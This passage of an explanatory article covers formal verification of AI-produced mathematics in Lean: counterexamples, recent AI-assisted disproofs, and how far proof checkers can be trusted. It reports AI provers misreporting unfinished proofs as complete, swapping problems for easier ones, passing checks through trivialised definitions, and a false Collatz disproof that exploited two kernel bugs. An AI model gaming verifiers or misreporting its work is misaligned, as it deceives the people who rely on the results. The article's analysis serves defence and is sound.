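Low scores don't always mean that a model is bad at mathematics. DeepSeek V4 proves nearly everything it submits, but it usually runs out of turns before submitting anything. Vals AI also saw models repeatedly search for a theorem that does not exist, trying variations of its name instead of a new approach.

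Progress has been fast. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026, two systems had proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates in Lean. Lean now hosts a harder benchmark, lean-eval. Its organizers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch.

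These rates overstate how often the loop would settle a model's own claims. Every problem in ProofBench is a known theorem with a carefully checked statement, while a model's claim may be false, badly translated or beyond current mathematics.

### Refuting a claim

Refuting a claim about every object of some kind requires only one object and a proof that the claim fails for it. Refuting a claim that something exists is usually harder, because it requires a proof about every candidate.

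One example is the claim that an operation is commutative exactly when it is associative. Commutative means that a ∘ b = b ∘ a for all a and b, and associative means that (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c) for all a, b and c. The familiar operations support the claim, since addition and multiplication have both properties and subtraction and division have neither.

NAND, an operation on the two truth values, is a counterexample. It returns 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so it is commutative. But (0 NAND 0) NAND 1 is 1 NAND 1, which is 0, while 0 NAND (0 NAND 1) is 0 NAND 1, which is 1. In Lean, with `false` for 0 and `true` for 1:

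```lean
def nandOp (a b : Bool) : Bool := !(a && b)

example : ¬ ∀ (α : Type) (op : α → α → α),
    (∀ a b, op a b = op b a) ↔
      (∀ a b c, op (op a b) c = op a (op b c)) := by
  intro h
  have assoc := (h Bool nandOp).mp (by decide)
  exact absurd assoc (by decide)
```

The proof assumes the claim as `h` and applies it to NAND. The first `decide` checks commutativity on all four pairs of inputs, so the claim implies that NAND is associative. The second `decide` checks all eight triples and shows that it is not.

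This refutes the "exactly when", but associativity might still imply commutativity. The operation that returns its first argument rules that out too:

```lean
def firstOp (a _b : Bool) : Bool := a

example : (∀ a b c, firstOp (firstOp a b) c = firstOp a (firstOp b c)) ∧
    ¬ ∀ a b, firstOp a b = firstOp b a := by decide
```

Both groupings of a, b and c return a, so the operation is associative. It is not commutative, since 0 ∘ 1 is 0 and 1 ∘ 0 is 1. A computer could find both examples by checking every operation on two values, since there are only 16 and four of them are counterexamples to the claim.

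Small counterexamples can also refute research claims. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes agents that check the proofs in statistics papers with Lean. One published proposition stated that a certain measure of evidence averages at most 1, whatever rule an analyst uses to decide when to stop collecting data. The agents found a counterexample with a single fair coin and a stopping rule that depends on the coin, for which the average is 5/4. The proposition's authors had already published a correction, which the agents did not have.

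### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project asked the same kind of question about every ordered pair of 4,694 laws, which are equations that use an operation at most four times. A magma is a set with an operation that combines two elements. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second (*The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). Commutativity is law 43 and associativity is law 4512 (*The Latent Space of Equational Theories*, 2026). NAND shows that law 43 does not imply law 4512, and the first-argument operation shows that 4512 does not imply 43.

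One operation table can refute many implications at once. If a table satisfies k of the laws and violates the rest, none of those k implies any of the others, which settles k × (4694 − k) pairs. To prove the implications that hold, the project built software that converts the output of Vampire, an automated theorem prover, into Lean code. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) reuses that software to study combinations of laws that include associativity.

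Some false implications have no finite counterexample. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* describes two laws, named Asterix and Obelix. Asterix implies Obelix in every finite magma, but at least one infinite magma satisfies Asterix and violates Obelix. A search through finite tables would therefore never find a counterexample, and a search for a proof of the implication would also fail.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

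The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send n complex numbers to n complex numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is computed from its derivatives. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map can be inverted in a small region around that point. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

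In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)w, y + 3xw, 2x − 3x²y − x³z ), where w = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy)

Only two facts need checking. The determinant must be a nonzero constant, and F must send two different points to the same place, so that no inverse can exist. The second fact is arithmetic with fractions:

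```lean
def w (x y z : ℚ) : ℚ := (1 + x*y)^2 * z + y^2 * (4 + 3*x*y)

def F (x y z : ℚ) : ℚ × ℚ × ℚ :=
  ((1 + x*y) * w x y z, y + 3*x * w x y z, 2*x - 3*x^2*y - x^3*z)

example : F 0 0 (-1/4) = F 1 (-3/2) (13/2) := by norm_num [F, w]
```

Both sides equal (−1/4, 0, 0). The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a longer but routine calculation to check. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

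Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a map of this degree could have over a thousand non-constant terms. All of them cancel for this map, so a brute-force search would have been unlikely to find it.

A formal version also has to prove that the Jacobian determinant of F is −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did this in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They wrote each polynomial as an explicit expression, defined its derivatives by the usual algebraic rules, and proved that these agree with the derivatives of calculus. They also defined "polynomial inverse" and proved that F has none. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

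### Disproving the unit distance conjecture

Checking the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took far more work. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some positive c, and the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, which would mean that the exponent for the maximum number of pairs also tends to 1. Most mathematicians agreed, according to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*.

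In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that some arrangements keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. The disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements and an argument that covers all of them.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, published a shorter version that they had checked by hand. It runs roughly as follows:

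1. Take a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a space with f complex coordinates. The lattice comes from a number field, an extension of the rational numbers.
2. Choose the field so that the lattice contains very many vectors whose every coordinate has absolute value 1.
3. Shifting a lattice point by one of these vectors gives another lattice point. Keep only the first coordinate of each point, which places the points in a plane, and the two are exactly distance 1 apart.
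4. Keep the lattice points inside a bounded window. There are at most A^f of them, and at least B^f / 2 pairs at distance 1, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f.

As f grows, n points therefore have at least n^(log B / log A) / 2 such pairs. Alon and colleagues calculate an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount above 1 is enough.

The hardest part to formalize is the supply of number fields, which rests on theorems from the 1960s. Aleph Prover formalized the disproof within about a week, in 33,087 lines of Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) explains that the result is conditional on two textbook theorems that Mathlib lacked, down from about 30 at the start. Software checked the proof, but people had to check that the main statement matched the conjecture and that the two assumed theorems matched the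 textbooks. After the first round, Buzzard found errors in the assumed theorems that Lean could not have caught, because it does not check assumptions. Aleph Prover then corrected them.

Another Lean proof needs no such assumptions but establishes less. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes a one-page argument by Alpöge, which AI agents turned into Lean in one working day in June 2026. It shows that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit-distance pairs. This refutes the conjecture as Erdős stated it in 1946, with one C for all n. But C/log log n still shrinks to 0, so the theorem does not rule out an exponent that tends to 1, and a headline that "Lean has confirmed the disproof" could refer to either this proof or the one that needs assumptions.

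### When the report and the file disagree

When a model finishes a search, it usually writes a message about what it achieved, and that message can be wrong even when everything Lean accepted is valid.

Sometimes the message describes an unfinished proof as finished. In an earlier run on ProofBench, Aleph Prover's service reported proving all 100 problems, but Vals AI found that one proof still had a gap when its $75 budget ran out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects larger measurements. In one study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on a placeholder. In another, ten models carried out scientific workflows in the coding tool Claude Code, and three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Newer models may do better. Listing a proof's axioms reveals a placeholder even when the message describes the proof as finished.

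A proof checker does not detect when a model has replaced the original problem with a different one. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) describes models that rewrite a problem into something easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a swarm of research agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), an account of how agents moved a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean, reports that the first audit found 1,091 propositions reduced to `True`, which is trivial to prove. The full project build had also appeared to succeed, but it had compiled only one top-level file, which imported none of the translated files.

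She and Wang measured how often a model's verdict goes beyond its evidence. They took 23 results from three published statistics papers whose authors later corrected an error in a proof. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the results twice, once as an agent with Lean and once in a chat without tools. KAPPA, which divides the work among several agents, checked the same papers.

| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat without tools |
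|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Proved unconditionally in Lean, as the paper states it | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption, narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The chat was right about as often as the agent, so accuracy alone would not have shown how they differed. The chat's answer included no proof to check, and readers of the agent's answer could have mistaken a narrower theorem for the one in the paper.

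KAPPA avoids this by having one agent compare each formal statement with the paper before another tries to prove it, and by recording a fingerprint of the statement so that later changes are visible. Every assumption in the proof appears as a named hypothesis. The final report needs checking too. In a demonstration with two short lemmas, a separate agent found nine problems in the draft report, including a suggested correction that no reviewer had made. The first checks of the three published papers cost between $36 and $65 each and took two to three hours. KAPPA's developers designed this comparison themselves, and three papers are a small sample.

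*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that ties each acceptance to a particular file, so an agent cannot have one version reviewed and then submit another.

### Checking an informal proof step by step

A model often offers a proof in ordinary prose, and the reader wants to know whether it is right and, if not, where it first goes wrong. A Lean proof of the final theorem does not answer this. If the prose derives b from a and then c from b, a strong prover might derive c directly from a without detecting that b is false.

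Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe a system that uses Lean on individual steps:

1. A model splits the proof into small transitions, without repairing anything. For each one it records the facts available before and after, and the current goal.
2. It gives each transition a risk score from 0 to 1. The system concentrates on the earliest one that scores above 0.6 and on a few before it.
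3. It turns each selected transition into an explicit claim. For a split into cases, for example, the claim may be that the cases cover every possibility.
4. It translates the claim into Lean and scores how faithful the translation is. If the score is too low, it revises the translation.
5. It tries to prove claims that look right, and to refute claims that look wrong.
6. It reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a model weighs all the evidence and decides.

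A translation's faithfulness score is √(P × C) × H. P measures how well the Lean hypotheses match the original premises, C does the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall judgment that covers errors such as a reversed implication. Because the formula multiplies the scores, perfect hypotheses cannot make up for a wrong conclusion. A model assigns all three scores, so if it misreads a translation, the check can accept a bad one or reject a good one.

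If the prover runs out of time, or no translation scores high enough, the result is "inconclusive".

On 350 olympiad-style proofs, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 simply read the proof. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote all the proofs, so the gains may differ on the subtler mistakes of newer models.

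Lean helped only when the other parts of the system were in place. When Wang and colleagues loosened the faithfulness check, accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4's accuracy without Lean. When they stopped splitting the proofs into small transitions, accuracy fell to 60.9%.

### A theorem without an explanation

The natural-latents theorem has the opposite problem, a formal proof that began without any prose version. A latent is a variable V that is meant to capture what two observed quantities X and Y have in common. Its error is

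I(X; Y | V) + I(V; X | Y) + I(V; Y | X).

Here I(X; Y | V) measures how much information X and Y still share once V is known. The other two terms measure how much V reveals about X beyond what Y reveals, and about Y beyond what X reveals. V may involve randomness of its own. According to the theorem, for any finite X and Y, some latent computed from them without extra randomness has at most C times the error of any other latent, where the constant C is the same for all finite X and Y.

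The author and a collaborator once thought they could prove a similar result with a constant of 9, but other researchers found an invalid step. In 2026, after about a month of work with language models, the author published a Lean proof with C = 1771. The post explained the statement but not the proof, which the author considered unfit for human readers. It also did not explain where 1771 came from.

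Readers could still check the theorem. One had already formalized the statement of the same conjecture by hand, and the published files, with a little connecting code, proved that version too. This is good evidence that the published statement is the intended one, because the two people formalized the conjecture independently.

Others soon lowered the constant. When one contributor announced 698, Claude Opus 5 reviewed the work and confirmed that the proof compiled with only the standard axioms, but noted that the main theorems the project exported still had 1771. Claude Opus 5 also showed that a stronger version, which one of the contributors had wanted, is false. In that version, the non-random latent's first error term had to be no larger than the other latent's, and the constant applied only to the other two terms.

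By the autumn, contributors had a Lean proof with C below 7, along with a readable outline. A computer calculation outside Lean showed that C must be greater than 2. One participant expected that a proof with C close to the true constant would reveal more about why the theorem holds.

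## Checking the proof, and how far the checker can be trusted

Readers who accepted the natural-latents theorem before anyone had explained its proof were trusting Lean. How far that trust is justified depends on who wrote the proof and which checks the reader ran. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, from glancing at the editor to comparing the theorem with a trusted statement in an isolated environment. The simpler checks suit an honest author, who may make mistakes but wants a valid proof, while the strictest is for a malicious author, who may exploit bugs or disguise the statement.

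The manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This makes sense even if the model intends no deception, because training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output also rewards exploiting bugs in Lean.

### Check marks and the list of axioms

The quickest check is the pair of blue check marks that an editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They rule out a missing step or a `sorry` in that proof, and a buggy tactic that built a faulty term. They do not rule out a `sorry` in an earlier theorem that the proof cites, or a false axiom. Here is the false subtraction claim again, this time as an axiom:

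```lean
axiom subtract_then_add (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a

theorem one_eq_zero : 1 = 0 := subtract_then_add 0 1

#print axioms one_eq_zero
-- 'one_eq_zero' depends on axioms: [subtract_then_add]
```

In Lean, 0 − 1 is 0 on the natural numbers, so 0 − 1 + 1 computes to 1, but the axiom makes it equal to 0. The theorem follows from the axiom, so the kernel accepts it and the check marks appear. The second check, `#print axioms`, exposes the problem by listing an axiom besides Lean's three standard ones.

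Two of those three are familiar from earlier examples. `propext` makes logically equivalent propositions equal, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient. `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without specifying which. Together they imply the law of excluded middle, which states that for every proposition, either it or its negation holds:

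```lean
#print axioms Classical.em
-- 'Classical.em' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Mathematicians use this law constantly, so it is normal for a proof to depend on all three axioms. `Classical.choice` matters more to someone who wants an algorithm, because Lean cannot run a function that takes its result from this axiom. The author has to mark such a function `noncomputable`, which makes the problem visible. A program can still run if the axiom is used only in a proof about it.

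### Is the logic itself consistent?

If Lean's rules and axioms contradicted each other, even a kernel with no bugs would accept proofs of false statements. No proof in Lean can rule this out, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Logicians therefore compare Lean with set theory. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and ZFC∞ adds infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC∞ is.

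This result is not enough on its own, because a consistent system can still prove false statements about numbers. Suppose ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and someone adds the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". The new axiom is false, but Gödel's theorem implies that the enlarged system is still consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, shows that Lean and the set theory ZFC∞ prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of them. A mathematician who trusts ZFC∞ on such statements therefore has the same reason to trust Lean's logic, though not yet the program that implements it.

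### Proof by compiled code

The kernel evaluates expressions step by step, which is slow for large calculations. Lean can also compile an expression to machine code, which runs much faster. The tactic `decide +native` does this and records the answer as an axiom, so the kernel accepts the answer without repeating the calculation.

The reader then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. A developer can attach an instruction to a definition that makes the compiler run a different, faster function in its place. The kernel uses the original definition, but the compiled code uses the replacement. If the two give different results for even one input, a compiled calculation can prove a false statement, so the reader also has to trust every replacement in every imported library.

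The Lean Language Reference describes compiled evaluation as generally trustworthy inside a vetted tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. Using it without restriction is riskier. Up to version 4.28, `#print axioms` reported a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, however many calculations a proof left to the compiler. Since version 4.29, tactics that use compiled evaluation have added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see exactly what the proof assumes. External checkers cannot check those calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Authors who need an independent check can use `decide +kernel`, which is slower but has the kernel do the calculation and adds no such axiom.

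### Replay and comparator

Building a Lean project runs its author's code. A tactic is a program that runs while Lean processes the file, and it can do anything a program can do, including adding a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it.

The third check, lean4checker, catches this. Lean stores finished declarations in `.olean` files, and lean4checker reads those files and rechecks every proof with the kernel. It also catches accidental bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has checked, for example when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. But it assumes that the stored files have a valid structure, and it runs after the author's code, which may already have taken control of the computer.

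In May 2025, Jason Rute called in the Zulip Chat Archive for a stronger checker that people could reasonably use on AI-generated proofs and proofs submitted for a bounty. He wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure of the checker like a kernel bug, even if the fault lay outside the kernel. In the same year, published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, turned out to rely on a bug in Lean.

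Comparator, the fourth check, now does roughly what Rute described:

1. The user writes the formal statement, called the challenge, in a trusted environment.
2. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which is meant to keep the proof's code away from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the proof term to a file that contains data instead of code to run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it validates that file and confirms that the proved statement matches the challenge. It then checks the proof with Lean's kernel, an independent checker called nanoda, or both.

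Redefining notation to disguise a statement does not help a prover, because comparator takes the statement from the challenge file, not the prover's file. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator's code and the sandbox, and assume that no flaw affects all the kernels at once. The challenge must also mean what the user thinks it means.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

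The Collatz conjecture states that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`.

Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof exploited a bug. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the bug to nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type that lists the ways to build its values, and a nested one uses itself inside another type:

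```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree can be defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel has to confirm that a nested definition like this is safe and then generate the rule for proofs by induction on it. For some of these definitions, the kernel left one part unchecked. Lean's front end, which translates ordinary source code for the kernel, does check that part, so only a program that bypassed the front end could trigger the bug.

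On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could make comparator wrongly accept a proof too.

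The disproof had also passed nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. Nanoda did not share the bug but had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed about a week earlier. The disproof passed the version from before that fix. The proof was constructed so that the expression Lean's kernel never inspected was one the old nanoda accepted. According to the postmortem, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light together because models had become strong enough to find them.

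A second kernel gives less protection against an AI system that searches for anything both kernels accept than against a prover that makes mistakes at random. A random mistake would almost never trigger separate bugs in both kernels, but a search can find a bad proof that combines them. The second kernel still helps, because the search needs two bugs instead of one, but only if the user keeps both kernels up to date.

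### Other bugs found in 2026

Other proof assistants besides Lean have such bugs. At one count, Agda's public issue tracker listed 83 proofs of falsehood, 9 of them still open, and in 2026 people using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. These numbers are a poor way to rank the systems, because they also depend on how many people and models are looking for bugs.

Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July, three days before the Collatz disproof appeared. Exploiting that bug required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator users were safe. The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes made by 10 August. Five fixed bugs that could let the kernel accept a false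 theorem, including the two from July, and two of the five affected comparator users who had not added an external checker.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes more repairs, dated 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of the bugs using the company's internal models. It came from the gap in definitional equality described earlier, where the kernel can accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. That gap is harmless on its own, but the kernel had saved time by storing successful comparisons in groups, as though a = c always followed from a = b and b = c. Its answer could therefore depend on which comparisons it had made before. An OpenAI agent used this to produce two false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. The developers fixed the bug by storing each comparison separately.

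The same release fixed a faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition. This time nanoda also accepted the false proof, so two kernels with separate code had the same flaw. The developers believe that Carneiro's Lean4Lean did not have it.

Two other problems in that release were in software the kernel relies on. Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs, could corrupt memory on machines with at least 18 GB free. Some Linux versions of Lean included an old release of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, that could give wrong results in rare cases. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also describes optional kernel extensions for calculating with numbers and text. The kernel's results therefore depend on more software than its own short source code.

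A bug can also mislead readers without affecting the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review method when it found the cause, a faulty low-level function for cutting up text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the first test release of 4.34.0.

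De Moura said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Openwall, a security site, compares the danger to an attack on a software supply chain. A company that relies on Lean-verified results may inherit a false one through a dependency that nobody examined.

### Thirty-six checkers

Testing alone is unlikely to find every such bug. As Carneiro points out, soundness bugs tend to occur in areas with few tests because the developer never thought of the error. A second programmer who writes a kernel from the same rules may well think of it.

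In February 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, the public test suite, had five checkers. Breitner described three of them as complete in a post in the Zulip Chat Archive. By late November, it had 36 entries, including kernels in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, though some entries are variants of one program. The suite had 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases with no required answer. Of the entries, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, and 11 gave the right answer on all 247 tests that have one.

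| Checker | Written in | Invalid proofs accepted, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 150 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 min |
| kiota | Rust | 0 | 147 (3 declined) | 36.8 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 143 (7 rejected) | 40.3 min |
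| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 144 (6 declined) | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 144 (6 declined) | 9.6 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 116 (1 rejected, 33 declined) | ran out of time |

A checker declines a test when it does not support a feature the test uses, and the Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declining. Declining is much less serious than accepting a false proof, because the user knows there is no verdict.

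A second check of all of Mathlib now takes about a minute of processor time with nano-lean, compared with more than half an hour for Lean's own kernel, so processing time is no longer much of a reason to skip it.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests are public and cover only errors that somebody has already thought of. The 36 entries are also not all independent. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes that program as derived from Lean's C++ kernel and likely to share some of its bugs. The Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a modified version of nanoda, with all the modifications written by Claude. Kiota is a better choice than nanobruijn for cross-checking nanoda's results because its developer wrote it from scratch, according to the Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

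Developers' descriptions of their checkers also need testing. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel written in Vow, a language designed for AI agents, as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the kernel accepts two of the invalid proofs.

### Proving a checker correct

One can prove, rather than test, that a checker accepts only proofs that Lean's formal rules allow. This does not require proving that the rules are consistent, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle.

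Carneiro began such a proof for Lean4Lean. He defined Lean's rules in Lean, wrote the checker in Lean too, and set out to prove that the checker follows the rules. The proof is only partial, and the Collatz bug was in a part it had not reached, the code for inductive types. That code is a port of the official kernel's, and the postmortem lists Lean4Lean among the affected checkers. No one could have finished a soundness proof for that code while it contained the bug.

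Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have soundness proofs. Neither gives a wrong answer on the Arena's tests, but each declines nine, including a large valid file from the cedar project. Users therefore still need another kernel for some real projects.

A soundness proof about a checker's source code does not cover the software that runs the checker. Lean4Lean and con-leche are written in Lean, so they normally run on the same runtime that had the memory bug in August. Nanoda has no soundness proof, but that bug could not affect it because it does not use Lean's runtime. Con-ron is written in Rust and also avoids Lean's runtime, but running it still requires trusting the Rust compiler. If the soundness proof is itself written in Lean, a Lean kernel has to check it, which is circular. Checking the proof with several kernels makes this less worrying, because an invalid proof would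 pass them all only if each had a bug that let it through.

### Can a formal proof still mislead?

Some proof engineers who work on AI security argue that formal proofs can mislead people much as technically true statistics can. They worry mainly that the statement being proved, or the model of the program, will not match what the user cares about. They also object that proof assistants were not built to withstand a dishonest author. ACL2, an older system, has a mode in which the user vouches for arbitrary code, and the engineers use it to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. A colleague would probably notice the vouching, but they assume that a language model will use whatever gets its proof accepted. Before the Collatz case, they knew of no language model that had backed up an overconfident claim with an obscure proof of falsehood, but they predicted that this would become more likely.

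The Lean developers accept much of this. They offer comparator as a defence against disguised statements and code that bypasses the kernel. On kernel bugs, they point out that the Collatz case exposed an error in a program, not in Lean's logic, and that getting past two kernels took two distinct bugs. In the Lean Language Reference, they promise to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. Their reply is convincing about the proof, since each of these measures makes cheating harder, but it does not resolve the worry about the statement. Their own manual lists a misleading challenge file among the problems that comparator does not solve.

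*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a different kernel design, long favoured by Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson. Theorems are protected data that only a few trusted functions can create. Tactics have to call those functions, so a buggy tactic cannot produce a false theorem, and the system does not need to store an enormous proof term. Isabelle also builds inductive types from simpler definitions outside its kernel. A mistake in that construction would normally cause an error, whereas a similar mistake in Lean's kernel led to a proof of `False`.

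Neither design is automatically sound, because a faulty trusted function in Isabelle would be as damaging as a faulty kernel in Lean. Storing proof terms lets anyone check them again later, with a repaired kernel or a completely different one. The kernel in Lean 4.35.0, which includes the summer's repairs, still accepts the Arena's entire copy of Mathlib, so no theorem in that copy depended on the bugs those repairs removed.

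## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026, four months after the false Collatz disproof, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. He published only Lean code, without a conventional paper, and there was far more code than anyone could read. It was the largest case yet for Lean's checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, before anyone could explain how it worked.

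### The hypothesis in Mathlib

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too many. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x · log x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 up. At one million, that bound is about 550.

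Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. When s has real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, so ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. For other values of s the sum does not converge, but exactly one complex-differentiable function agrees with it where it does and also covers every other complex number except 1. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib defines it like this:

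```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The three conditions are that ζ(s) is 0, that s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and that s is not 1. The last is there because a Lean function must return something for every input, even at 1, where zeta has no value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that the version Loeffler first announced lacked this condition. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if Mathlib's value for ζ(1) happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would be trivially false.

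Nobody had chosen that value. Mathlib's construction starts from a function Λ₀(s) that is defined everywhere, subtracts 1/s and 1/(1 − s), and multiplies the result by a factor that equals 1 at s = 1. Lean sets 1/0 to 0, so ζ(1) comes out as Λ₀(1) − 1. After what they call a lengthy and delicate computation, Loeffler and Stoll found that this is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. That makes ζ(1) about −0.98, so the first version had been correct by luck. Lean can derive it from the current one:

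```lean
example (h : RiemannHypothesis) (s : ℂ) (hs : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (hn : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) : s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  have h1 : s ≠ 1 := by
    intro e
    rw [e] at hs
    exact riemannZeta_one_ne_zero hs
  exact h s hs hn h1
```

The inner proof assumes that s is 1, which turns `hs` into ζ(1) = 0 and contradicts a Mathlib theorem.

Loeffler and Stoll warned that a slip like this could lead mathematicians to believe that an AI system had settled a conjecture when it had only exploited an odd corner case. By the time Alpöge needed the definition, specialists had reviewed it, and Mathlib contained proofs that the same `riemannZeta` has properties that the stub in the mistaken 2025 announcement lacks, including Euler's product formula over the primes.

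### What Alpöge released

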